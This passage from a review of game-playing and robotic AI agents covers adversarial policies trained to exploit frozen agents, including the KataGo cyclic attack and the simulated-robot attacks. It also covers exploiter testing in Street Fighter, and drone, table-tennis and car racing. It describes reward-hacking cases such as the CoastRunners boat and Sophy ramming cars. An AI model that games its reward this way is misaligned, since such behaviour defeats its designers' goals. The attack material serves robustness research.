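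Nguyen and colleagues conclude that researchers should be careful when evaluating agents against built-in opponents, and should also test them against trained agents. As an easy test, they suggest training opponents that repeat each action for a very long time, since an agent that loses to one repeated move clearly has a serious weakness.

### Which of these faults a champion would expose

Playing against a champion is a good way to test for the fault in Street Fighter II. A strong player who meets the same combination move several times will block it and strike back, so an agent that depends on it should start losing within a game or two. However, these matches reveal only the weaknesses that the champion comes across. Phillip's published results against ranked players did not show its weakness to crouching.

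The CoastRunners fault is different because the champion's skill has no bearing on it. Against the best CoastRunners player in the world, the agent could win by staying in the lagoon if the higher score won, but it would lose to anyone who completed the course if the first boat to finish won. The match would expose the faulty reward only if the organisers scored it by the real goal, and designers who have mistaken the score for the goal may well make the same mistake when they set the rules of the match.

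In fighting games this danger is small, since the reward and the match result both depend on knockouts or remaining health. It is larger when the result does not measure part of the goal. People could not tell from Sophy's lap times that it would ram other cars, and found out only by watching it race.

Bugs in the game also make it harder to compare the agent with the champion. The agent may win with a trick that exploits the game's physics in a way the champion has never seen. That is a legitimate advantage in Trackmania, but the champion may be able to learn the trick in an afternoon and win the next match, so a single result does not show which of them is the better driver.

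## Opponents that search for an agent's weaknesses

An opponent trained only to beat one agent can win with play that would lose to a beginner, while a human champion tries to win with the skills that beat other people. Some opponents trained this way have beaten programs far stronger than any human.

### Why a strong opponent can miss a weakness

Exploitability measures a policy's worst case. Write V(ν, π) for the average result that an opponent ν gets against the policy π, and V* for the result with perfect play on both sides. Then

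exploitability of π = (the largest V(ν, π) that any opponent can get) − V*

The opponent that gets this largest result is the best response to π. If the two sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, V* is zero.

The rock-paper-scissors policy from the earlier example plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, paper earns an average of 0.25 a round against it, rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.25. The best response is to play paper every time, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25 a round. A player who chooses each option a third of the time averages zero against it. No opponent can exploit that player, but a million rounds between the two would end roughly even, and favouring rock would not hurt the policy's results. Always playing paper does exploit the bias, although it loses every round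 to an opponent who notices and switches to scissors.

Even an opponent who tries paper on a hunch needs about 44 rounds for the average winnings to stand two standard errors above zero, because the result of a single round has a standard deviation of 0.83. A champion who plays only a handful of games is unlikely to detect a bias of this size.

Nobody can calculate the best response to an agent in a complex video game, so researchers approximate it by training an opponent against the agent. If that opponent wins, the agent is at least as exploitable as the result shows, but an agent that beats it might still lose to an opponent trained by another method.

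### Simulated robots that win lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had trained for simulated physical contests. There were four games: a humanoid robot tries to run past a blocker to a finish line, a humanoid takes a penalty kick against a goalkeeper, two humanoids wrestle, and two four-legged robots wrestle. The agents had learned by self-play for at least 680 million steps, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents.

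The researchers froze the policy of one agent, called the victim, and trained a new opponent, the attacker, against it. The attacker received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. It had access to the victim's actions but not to its network weights. Because the frozen victim was in effect a fixed part of the game environment, an ordinary single-player algorithm could train the attacker. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's own training, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

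In the running game, the new blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The new blocker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The new blocker won because it had learned postures that disrupted this particular runner. The runner's unfamiliarity with such an opponent does not explain the wins, since a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp were also unlike anything in the runner's training, and each won less than 1% of the time.

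To confirm this, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker by replacing its position in the runner's observations with fixed values. The table gives the blocker's win rate.

| Blocker | Visible to the runner | Hidden from the runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Trained to beat this runner | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it could not see a normal blocker, but became almost unbeatable when it could not see the specially trained one. The specially trained blocker had therefore been winning because of how the runner reacted to seeing it, and had hardly blocked at all.

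The method worked less well in wrestling, where a humanoid that falls over loses. The new opponent learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the kneeling opponent, but that opponent won only 62% and 45% of its matches against two other victims, fewer than normal opponents did. The method did badly against four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an opponent can confuse a victim more easily when the opponent's body supplies more of the victim's observations (24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for a four-legged robot). But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

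Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against this blocker lost its ability to deal with the normal one. When the researchers trained the runner against both, the normal blocker's win rate rose only from 48% to 57%. They then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the resulting blockers won at least as often as the first attacking blocker had. These blockers lay down where the runner would trip over them, which is at least a form of blocking, so the retraining may have protected the runner against postures that merely confuse it.

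All these agents played below human level, and their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training.

### Testing Street Fighter agents with trained exploiters

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) built *FightLadder*, a platform for testing agents on five fighting games, and measured exploitability in Street Fighter II. Both sides played Ryu. The agents worked from screen images and could perform each special move as a single action.

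The researchers compared several ways of training two players. In the simplest, independent learning, each player trains only against the current version of the other. A variant makes one player learn much more slowly, which in theory helps the pair settle. Fictitious self-play draws opponents evenly from all earlier versions.

A fourth method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), treats the stored policies as the moves of a small game. It calculates an equilibrium mix of them, trains a best response to that mix, and adds the new policy to the store. In rock-paper-scissors, if the store holds only "always rock" and "always paper", the equilibrium is to play paper every time, and the best response is scissors. Once scissors is added, the equilibrium becomes a third of each, and no new policy can beat it on average.

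DeepMind developed league training for StarCraft II. In this method, a main agent trains alongside "exploiters", some of which look for weaknesses in the main agent and others for weaknesses in the whole population of agents. Tencent's training for Naruto Mobile used similar roles.

Li and colleagues took the highest-rated agent from each method, froze it, and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. They repeated this three times. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the agent on the left of the screen and the second is for the agent on the right.

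| Training method | Best Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent, one side slower | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Built-in opponent only | – | 99% / 99% |

An unexploitable agent would hold the exploiter to a win rate of about 50% here, because two equally good players each win half their games, but none of the agents came close to doing so.

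A higher rating also didn't give an agent much protection. The left-hand league agent was rated about 600 points above its counterpart from fictitious self-play, a gap that corresponds to winning 97% of games, but the exploiter still beat it 94% of the time. The league also trained for more than twice as many steps, which may explain part of its higher rating. Li and colleagues conclude that two-player training helps somewhat compared with training only against the built-in opponent. The table supports this, but the improvement is small.

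People could beat these agents without any training runs. The agents had learned to defend when a human attacked, but they lost fairly consistently to a defensive posture combined with well-timed low kicks. Crouching had similarly beaten the 2017 Melee agent.

The Street Fighter agents were not very strong, however. The built-in opponent had ratings of 1395 and 1541, higher than those of most of the trained agents. Researchers needed a clearly strong agent to find out whether great skill removes such weaknesses.

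### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play. Its policy network suggests moves, its value network estimates the chance of winning, and it uses both to search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits" per move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits.

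Researchers trained an attacker against frozen versions of KataGo, using only the attacker's moves as training data. When searching, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions, then against stronger ones, and finally against versions that searched more.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When Wang and colleagues then blocked early passing, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

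The researchers attacked the patched version of KataGo and found a more serious flaw. The new attacker leads KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo has plenty of chances to save the ring but does not take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

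This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Extra search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games (95% Wilson interval: 58% to 83%).

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. Rankings built from ordinary games are based on the assumption that such cycles are rare among strong players, so KataGo's rating did not reveal this weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw.

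#### People could copy the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several strong programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

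Pelrine's success shows that the weakness is a general failure to evaluate ring-shaped groups correctly, because a memorised sequence of moves that confused one network would have been far less useful to him. The trained attacker adapted less well than people did. Without retraining, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program.

### Defences that stopped one attack and not the next

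In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and won 0 of 50 games against one of the new networks at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

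Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker searched for new exploits and KataGo then trained against them, over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

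| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
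| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rule against repeating a position forbids it. The other attacks are variations on the ring. A human barely notices the differences between these variations and can defend against each about equally well, but a network that has learned to handle one may still fail against another.

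The defences made KataGo harder to beat, as the 4% in the table shows, and training it to resist one fixed attack took little computing. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. But the last attacker still used only 26% as much computing as the network it beat, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5%.

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. The transformer also lost, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it. Firoiu's team had explained the Melee agent's weakness similarly. Tseng's team has not tested this explanation directly, and suggests trying methods such as PSRO that might discover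 the attack during training. The Street Fighter results give some reason for caution about such methods, although those agents were much weaker players.

### Thousands of people against OpenAI Five

OpenAI had already let the public look for weaknesses in a simpler agent that played one-on-one games of Dota 2. In this battle game, each side tries to destroy the other's base. At a tournament in 2017, visitors played the agent more than 1,000 times and tried to win by any means. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* sorts the successful exploits into three types. In one, the player repeatedly lured the computer-controlled soldiers on the agent's side into a chase, until dozens were following the player around the map.

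Its successor, OpenAI Five, controlled all five characters on a team and had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2. After it beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI opened it to the public to find out whether people could beat it reliably (OpenAI, 2019). The game was limited to 17 heroes.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five over four days. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them, counting games the humans abandoned as wins, and lost 42 games to 29 teams. GamesBeat reported 4,075 wins, apparently leaving out the abandoned games. If so, OpenAI Five won 99.0% of the games that both sides finished.

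The losses were spread very unevenly. GamesBeat reports that the first human win came after 459 games, and that the teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. One team took 10 of the 42 wins, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), and only three others won three in a row. ONE Esports reports that the team with ten wins won them in a row using the same strategy, "split-pushing", or attacking along separate routes so that the defenders cannot gather in one place.

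The team had probably found a method that worked repeatedly, because luck is a poor explanation for ten straight wins. A team with a 24% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row about once in 1.6 million attempts, and even an evenly matched team would do so only once in 1,024. Earlier in training, OpenAI Five had favoured large group fights and fell behind when its opponents avoided them. Split-pushing also avoids such fights, so the final agent may have kept some of this weakness, but the public games alone are not enough to confirm it.

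The 99.4% averages over everyone who turned up, and says almost nothing about the chances of a team that knew the trick.

The evidence from Rocket League, a football game played with rocket-powered cars, is less useful. A community of hobbyists trained an agent called Nexto by reinforcement learning. PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League* reports that someone built tools to run it in ranked online matches, which Nexto's developers did not condone. Gizmodo's *Machine Learning AI Has Beat Chess* reports that even top players had trouble against it. Kotaku quotes RLGym, the group behind Nexto, as saying that one good result was that "a ton of people" were now looking for behaviours to exploit. This is evidence that people were searching for weaknesses, but not that they found a reliable exploit. Ranked matches are also a poor test, because players who think they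 are facing a person have no reason to look for a program's weaknesses.

### Is a frozen agent a fair target?

A defender of these agents could reply that the attackers had an advantage no human opponent gets. The cyclic attacker trained for 2,223 GPU days (days of work by one graphics processor), about 14% of KataGo's own training, while KataGo could not learn from its losses. A human who loses to a strange trick thinks about it and plays differently next time. If a champion's memory could be wiped after every game, an opponent with millions of attempts would probably find tricks that worked on the champion too.

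It is hard to compare agents and people directly by exploitability, because nobody has measured a person's exploitability in the same way. A 97% win rate against KataGo does not show that KataGo is worse at Go than a professional.

It is a weaker defence of the agents themselves, because the agents in the champion matches did not learn during play either, and nor do most systems outside games. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. An attacker who can obtain a copy may therefore practise against the exact policy in use.

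Not every attack needs long practice. One professional found the Melee crouch at a tournament, and a Dota 2 team found its winning strategy within four days. In Go, the long search had to happen only once, and people could then learn the result from game records. Automated searches may also come to need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that looks for game situations in which an agent makes mistakes, without training an opponent.

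Attempts to defend KataGo also show what might happen if an agent could adapt between games. KataGo's developer retrained it after its losses, and it learned to stop the attack it had practised against, but it kept losing to new variations. A human novice can defend against such variations once someone has explained the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the agent during play, while an attacker is searching for an exploit. Such an agent would be more like a human opponent, but it would have to learn to stop new variations after only a few defeats, which existing networks failed to do even with many examples.

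The results do not apply equally to every game in which agents have beaten champions. In a time trial, such an attack is impossible because no opponent can steer the car into unfamiliar situations. In a race, a driver who does not mind crashing can ruin anyone's result. Even the best possible policy may be exploitable when players' interests partly coincide, so Gleave and colleagues left driving out. A test of Gran Turismo Sophy would need attackers that are also rewarded for finishing well. Fighting games do not need this condition because one player's win is always the other's loss, and there a trained exploiter is a harder test than another match against a champion.

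## From games to machines: racing drones, table tennis and full-size cars

Gran Turismo Sophy trained in the same software it later raced in, so what it had learned about the car still applied in races. No simulator perfectly reproduces a physical machine. The battery weakens during a run, the camera image blurs, and the airflow around the machine takes a lot of computation to simulate.

In simulation-to-reality transfer, developers train a policy in simulation and then use the same network to control a physical machine. This differs from reusing a training recipe, such as a reward for progress or a critic with extra information, to train a new network for a new task. The robots described below share parts of Sophy's recipe, but each has its own network, trained in a simulator of that machine.

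### Swift: correcting a simulator with 50 seconds of flight

Drone-racing pilots wear headsets that show the view from a camera on their aircraft, which they steer through a series of gates at speeds that can reach 100 kilometres an hour or more. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced an autonomous drone called Swift against three human champions. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven square gates.

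Swift's perception system estimates where the drone is by combining motion-sensor readings with the gates it detects in the camera image. The policy then receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for its previous action. It outputs the total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands a human pilot gives. The network has two layers of 128 units, as did the 2017 Melee agent's.

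The reward at each step is

r = λ₁(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + r_view + r_smooth − r_crash

where d is the distance to the next gate and λ₁ is a weight. The first term pays for progress, as Sophy's reward did. The second pays the drone for pointing its camera at the next gate, because seeing the gate improves its estimate of its own position. The third favours smooth commands, and a crash costs 5 and ends the attempt. One hundred simulated drones practised in parallel for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on a single workstation. As with the camera-driven Gran Turismo agents, the critic received exact information that the policy did not.

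A policy trained only in an idealised simulator performs poorly on a real drone. The real drone accelerates differently from the simulated one, and its estimate of its own position drifts at high speed. Kaufmann and colleagues measured both errors by flying the drone with their first policy on the real track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system of cameras around the room recorded its true position.

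They found that the error in acceleration was largely predictable, so they added a correction to the simulator:

a_corrected = a_simulated + a_residual(s, c)

Here, s is the drone's state and c is the commanded thrust. To find the residual, the simulator looks up the five most similar moments in the recorded flights. If the real drone's acceleration at those moments was 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 metres per second squared less than predicted, the simulator subtracts the average, 1.6, from its predicted acceleration.

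The error in estimated position was more random, so a single average would not have reproduced it. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that lets the simulator draw a different, plausible drift for each practice flight. They then trained the policy for another 20 million steps with both corrections.

In simulated tests with realistic errors, three other methods, including one that followed a precomputed fastest path, failed to complete a single lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unfair because only Swift had learned from the recorded flights. When they gave the other methods the same model of the position errors, all three improved, but Swift was still the only one that reliably finished.

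#### Fifteen wins in 25 races

The human pilots had a week to practise on the track.

| Opponent | Title | Swift's wins | Races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 5 | 9 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP International Open World Cup champion | 4 | 7 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 6 | 9 |
| Total | | 15 | 25 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 41% to 77% for its win rate. An evenly matched drone would win at least that many about one time in five. The lap times are stronger evidence of Swift's speed. It set the fastest race time by half a second, and over hundreds of laps it was faster on average than the pilots and more consistent. Some of that gap arose because the pilots chose not to push for speed on every lap.

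Of Swift's ten losses, four came from hitting the other drone, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, while a human with a clear lead could slow down. It also had none of the training in passing and avoiding contact that Sophy needed to win races.

Swift also had a latency of 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and took off 120 milliseconds earlier on average. Its motion sensors measured accelerations that pilots on the ground could not feel. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

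A change in lighting could make Swift fail, because its gate detector relied on the track looking as it had in training. The policy was also not trained to recover from a crash, whereas a human pilot can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still works. The policy transferred successfully to one real track, after its developers had recorded flights there with equipment that most places don't have.

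### Abu Dhabi, April 2025: one camera and no motion capture

Drones in a race in Abu Dhabi flew without that equipment. The organisers designed the drones and the course, banned external positioning systems, and did not let teams measure the track precisely. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

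The course ran through 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, in a hall measuring 100 × 30 metres. Drones had to fly it twice. At one point, they went through a gate and then dived back through another directly below it. The competition took place on 11 and 12 April, according to Bahnam and colleagues. TU Delft dates the win to Saturday 14 April, but 14 April was a Monday.

Without motion capture, the team could not build an error model like Swift's, so it relied on domain randomisation. This method varies the simulator's settings between practice flights, so the policy has to work across a range of possible drones. For example, if the team's best estimate of a motor's thrust is 10 and the randomisation is 40%, the simulated value can be anywhere from 6 to 14. The real drone then only has to fall within that range. On the fastest lap, measured forces sometimes fell outside a 30% range, but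 the drone still finished.

The policy had three layers of 64 units and sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. A separate network found the gates in the camera image.

Of the several versions the team trained, the most reliable completed 88% of 43 flights in about 23 seconds each, while a version that took about 17 seconds completed five of seven. The faster versions generally used less randomisation, but they also had different rewards, so these flights don't show how much the randomisation alone reduced speed.

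Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates did not, because the simulator left out the vision errors that caused some of the real crashes. Hardware problems caused other crashes. Hard turns overloaded the accelerometer, and electrical interference from a bent camera cable corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten recorded flights. The drone could finish with half its images corrupted, but in the flight with 75% corrupted, it missed a gate and crashed.

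The contest with humans was a knockout, with one race per round.

| Round | Delft drone (s) | Human pilot | Human time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 | Vicent | None |
| Semi-final | 16.59 | Killian | None |
| Final | None | Yuki | None |

All three pilots were former world champions, and none of them has a recorded time against the Delft drone. Neither side has a recorded time for the final, so Delft probably won because its drone got further. A pilot who had flown a clean race at normal speed would have won it. However, times from other heats suggest that the drone was much faster, since the best human time was 19.14 seconds.

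This was a more independent test than Swift's, because the developers controlled neither the track nor the hardware. But there were only three races, and the drone still could not detect other aircraft. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, it flew into one that it was about to lap and finished third.

ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, reports that at the next championship, in January 2026, the human world champion MinChan Kim narrowly beat an autonomous drone in a best-of-nine match that went to the last race. Delft's team won the main multi-drone race at that event, so it had apparently made progress on avoiding collisions. *On Your Own* (2025), a paper on drone racing in halls without motion capture, lists safe racing between humans and robots as an open problem.

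### Ace: a robot that plays table tennis

A table tennis robot cannot ignore its opponent, because every shot it has to return comes from the other player. Sony AI, which also developed Sophy, built one called Ace. It has an arm with eight joints, according to Science Japan, and nine cameras around the court. Fortune's *Meet Ace, the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (2026) explains that Ace measures spin by following the logo on the ball.

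Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* gives the robot's total latency as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball travelling at 15 metres a second crosses the 2.74-metre table in 183 milliseconds, so a human has to start moving before the opponent hits it. Ace can watch part of the flight before it moves, and its cameras record the ball from several sides at once.

#### The peer-reviewed results

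The *Nature* paper on the table tennis robot Ace, by Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues (2026), covers matches from April 2025. Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had more than ten years' experience and trained for about 20 hours a week. It lost both its matches against professionals but took one game. *Inside Project Ace* describes the robot as beating "elite university and professional" players, although it did not win a match against a professional in these results.

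#### The company's later results

Sony AI then improved Ace, which played eight professionals between February and April 2026. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the scores, which have not been peer-reviewed. The table counts best-of-three matches, and its rankings come from separate lists for women and men.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Ace's wins–losses | External umpires |
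|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 2–0 | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 3–0 | Yes |
| Shiomi, two sessions | 32 (women) | 5–1 | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 3–0 | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 1–2 | Yes |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 2–0 | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 1–1 | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0–3 | No |
| Total | | 17–7 | |

Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women and four of ten against men. Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist who lost to Ace, thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because men with more power or a better serve might break through its defence. Ono had the lowest ranking of the eight but won every match. He may have found a weakness that the others missed, or he may have met an earlier, weaker version.

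The post says that licensed umpires officiated at all the matches, but a footnote says that five of the nine sessions were internal tests with no external umpires. In the other four sessions, Ace won seven matches and lost three. Several games ended 11–10, although the international rules require a two-point lead, so the "official competition rules" must have included a deciding point at 10–10.

Every player started with no experience against Ace, whereas Sony AI had retrained the robot on shots from its earlier matches, including some against professionals. Only Shiomi came back for a second session, and she lost both matches after winning one of four in her first. Hirano said the robot was very hard to play against because she could not read its state of mind as she would a human's. More practice might reduce Ace's advantage, but one returning player is too few to tell.

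#### What Ace learned and what came from elsewhere

Ace learned to return the ball through reinforcement learning. Its policy has about 4.5 million weights and its critic about 51.5 million. For each shot, the policy receives one of nine instructions, each pairing one of three targets with one of three kinds of spin. During a match, Ace picks these instructions at random so that opponents cannot predict its shots.

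Professionals gave Ace less time to react, so Sony AI added a reward for getting into position early. It has roughly the form

r ∝ D × Δt / Δx

where D measures how freely the arm can move when it hits the ball, Δt is the time between the bounce and the hit, and Δx is how far the robot's base moves in that time. A robot that reaches the right place before the bounce has a small Δx and earns more than one that is still moving. Hirano noticed that the robot always seemed to be waiting for the ball, and that this made its shots hard to read.

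Ace's serves come from a separate program that searches in simulation for fast, heavily spinning serves. The developers then test these on the robot. At first, every simulated serve used the same toss, and many failed on the robot. After Sony AI varied the toss in simulation, much as the Delft team had varied its simulated drone, far fewer failed.

The simulator uses equations, combined with learned corrections, to model the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket. This is similar to Swift's approach. Each series of matches supplied data for improving both the equations and the corrections. Sony AI also changed the robot, cutting over 4 kilograms from its base and fitting stronger motors, so the later results don't show how much of the improvement came from better learning.

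Like Sophy, Ace learned by trial and error in simulation, and its developers retrained it after a defeat. Sophy could use copies of itself as strong opponents, but Ace's training used shots that real opponents had hit, so it had to play stronger people to learn what their shots were like. Ace also faced physical limits that Sophy did not. It matched the professionals' shot speed but could not produce as much spin.

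### Full-size race cars

The Abu Dhabi league that ran the drone race also races driverless cars, which are modified single-seaters with 550 horsepower. At the first event, in April 2024, the best autonomous lap was about ten seconds slower than one by Daniil Kvyat, who raced in Formula 1 until 2020. *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, a review of autonomous racing by Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues (2026), reports that some cars stopped on the track when they came close to another, and others queued behind them. Later that year, an autonomous car due to face Kvyat at Suzuka in Japan crashed during its warm-up, according to GPblog's *Ex-F1 driver faced off against AI car in man vs machine challenge*.

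By November 2025, the gap in Abu Dhabi was much smaller. The Technical University of Munich's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi* gives Kvyat's best lap as 57.57 seconds and the university's car's best as 59.1, a difference of 2.7%. The autonomous car crossed the line first, according to Khaleej Times' *Human vs AI at Yas Marina* (2025). This was not a meaningful win, because Kvyat had started ten seconds behind and the format did not allow him to overtake.

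Autonomous Vehicle International reports that autonomous cars beat "human benchmark lap times" by fractions of a second in qualifying. If so, the benchmark laps were probably slower than Kvyat's, since he still had a clear advantage at the event.

In September 2026, the league held its first race away from Abu Dhabi, at Imola in Italy. The cars were a few seconds slower than human drivers there, according to *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026). The teams had a digital copy of the circuit but only ten days of testing. *A2RL's first international race brings autonomous thrills to legendary circuit* reports that the Munich car, which had won both previous championships, retired with a brake problem after the formation lap.

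#### Mostly engineered software

These results provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, because the cars generally don't drive with a learned policy like Sophy's. Amaritei and colleagues describe a conventional chain of programs in which one locates the car and its rivals, another plans a path, and a third calculates the steering, throttle and braking needed to follow it. The Munich car also has a full map of the track before the race. The review describes reinforcement learning as promising for the future, particularly for deciding when an overtake is worth the risk.

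In 2022, J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, wrote a commentary in *Nature* on what Sophy meant for real vehicles. In his view, self-driving cars could eventually come to rely more on neural networks than they did then. The drones support this idea, since a learned policy now controls the motors of a machine that has beaten world champions. Full-size race cars had not adopted this approach by early 2026, at least for choosing their path and controlling the car. This doesn't refute Gerdes, who set no deadline, but it does show that winning in a driving game did not quickly change how engineers build race cars.

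#### Tyres, time and the cost of a crash

One obstacle is that a real car's handling changes as it drives. Tyres grip poorly when cold, better at their working temperature, and worse again when they overheat or wear out. According to *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026), cars in the 2024 race started each session on cold tyres and the teams could not intervene, so the software had to manage the warm-up alone.

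Without the extra grip that a car's wings provide, the highest speed at which it can take a corner is

v = √(μgR)

where μ is the tyres' grip, g is gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and R is the corner's radius. In a corner with a 100-metre radius, a car with a grip of 1.5 can travel at 38.4 metres a second. If cold tyres reduce the grip to 1.2, the limit falls to 34.3. A car that still enters at 38.4 can only follow a curve with a radius of 125 metres, so it runs off the road.

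A real car's grip can change within a lap. A policy can learn to adjust if its training covers enough variation in grip and its sensors can detect the change. But the early Gran Turismo agent needed five days of retraining after a single update to its car's handling.

Practice time is another limit. Sophy drove for more than 45,000 hours, while the Abu Dhabi league's organisers cite just over 5,000 hours of simulated testing and racing for all of 2025. Running more simulations would be easy, but the results would depend on how well the simulator models tyres, and checking that requires driving on a real track.

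Crashes also limit what developers can try. A simulated drone that crashes loses 5 points and starts again, and the Delft team could repair its 966-gram drone and recalibrate the camera after one flight. A full-size car is far more expensive to repair and can injure people. Sophy recovered from its opening collision at Sarthe to win, but the same collision might well have put a real car out of the race.

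Engineers therefore leave wide safety margins. Amaritei and colleagues note that the league's cars keep a safe distance when a human driver approaches. A driver who knows this can take the line into a corner first and expect the car to back off. To remove that weakness, a car would have to practise racing closely against people, where mistakes do the most harm.

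## From one game to unfamiliar games and open-ended tasks

Neither Gran Turismo Sophy nor any Melee agent can play the other's game. A person who plays one well can learn the other, and will understand its aim within minutes even if they play badly at first.

A game-playing system can be general in three ways: a single policy can play many games, a single algorithm can learn many games by training a new network for each, or an agent can work out an unfamiliar game while playing it.

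The agents that beat champions mostly show that an algorithm can be reused. For example, Sophy and the racing drone Swift were trained with the same method but have separate networks. A few agents handle some variety within one game, such as Faynt, which plays 26 Melee characters, and later versions of Sophy, which drive hundreds of cars. No agent that beat a champion learned to play a new game during a match.

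### One algorithm for 150 tasks

Reusing an algorithm on a new task normally takes a lot of adjustment. Sophy's developers had to change their penalties just to move to a faster track. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) set out to avoid most of this work. They trained their algorithm, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks with almost all the same settings. The main exception was the amount of training per step of play, which they matched to each benchmark's budget.

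Dreamer has a policy and a critic, like most of the champion-beating agents, and also a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from each action. The world model compresses the current observation into a code z and keeps a memory h of what came before. After an action a, it calculates

h′ = f(h, z, a)

ẑ′ ~ p(ẑ′ | h′)

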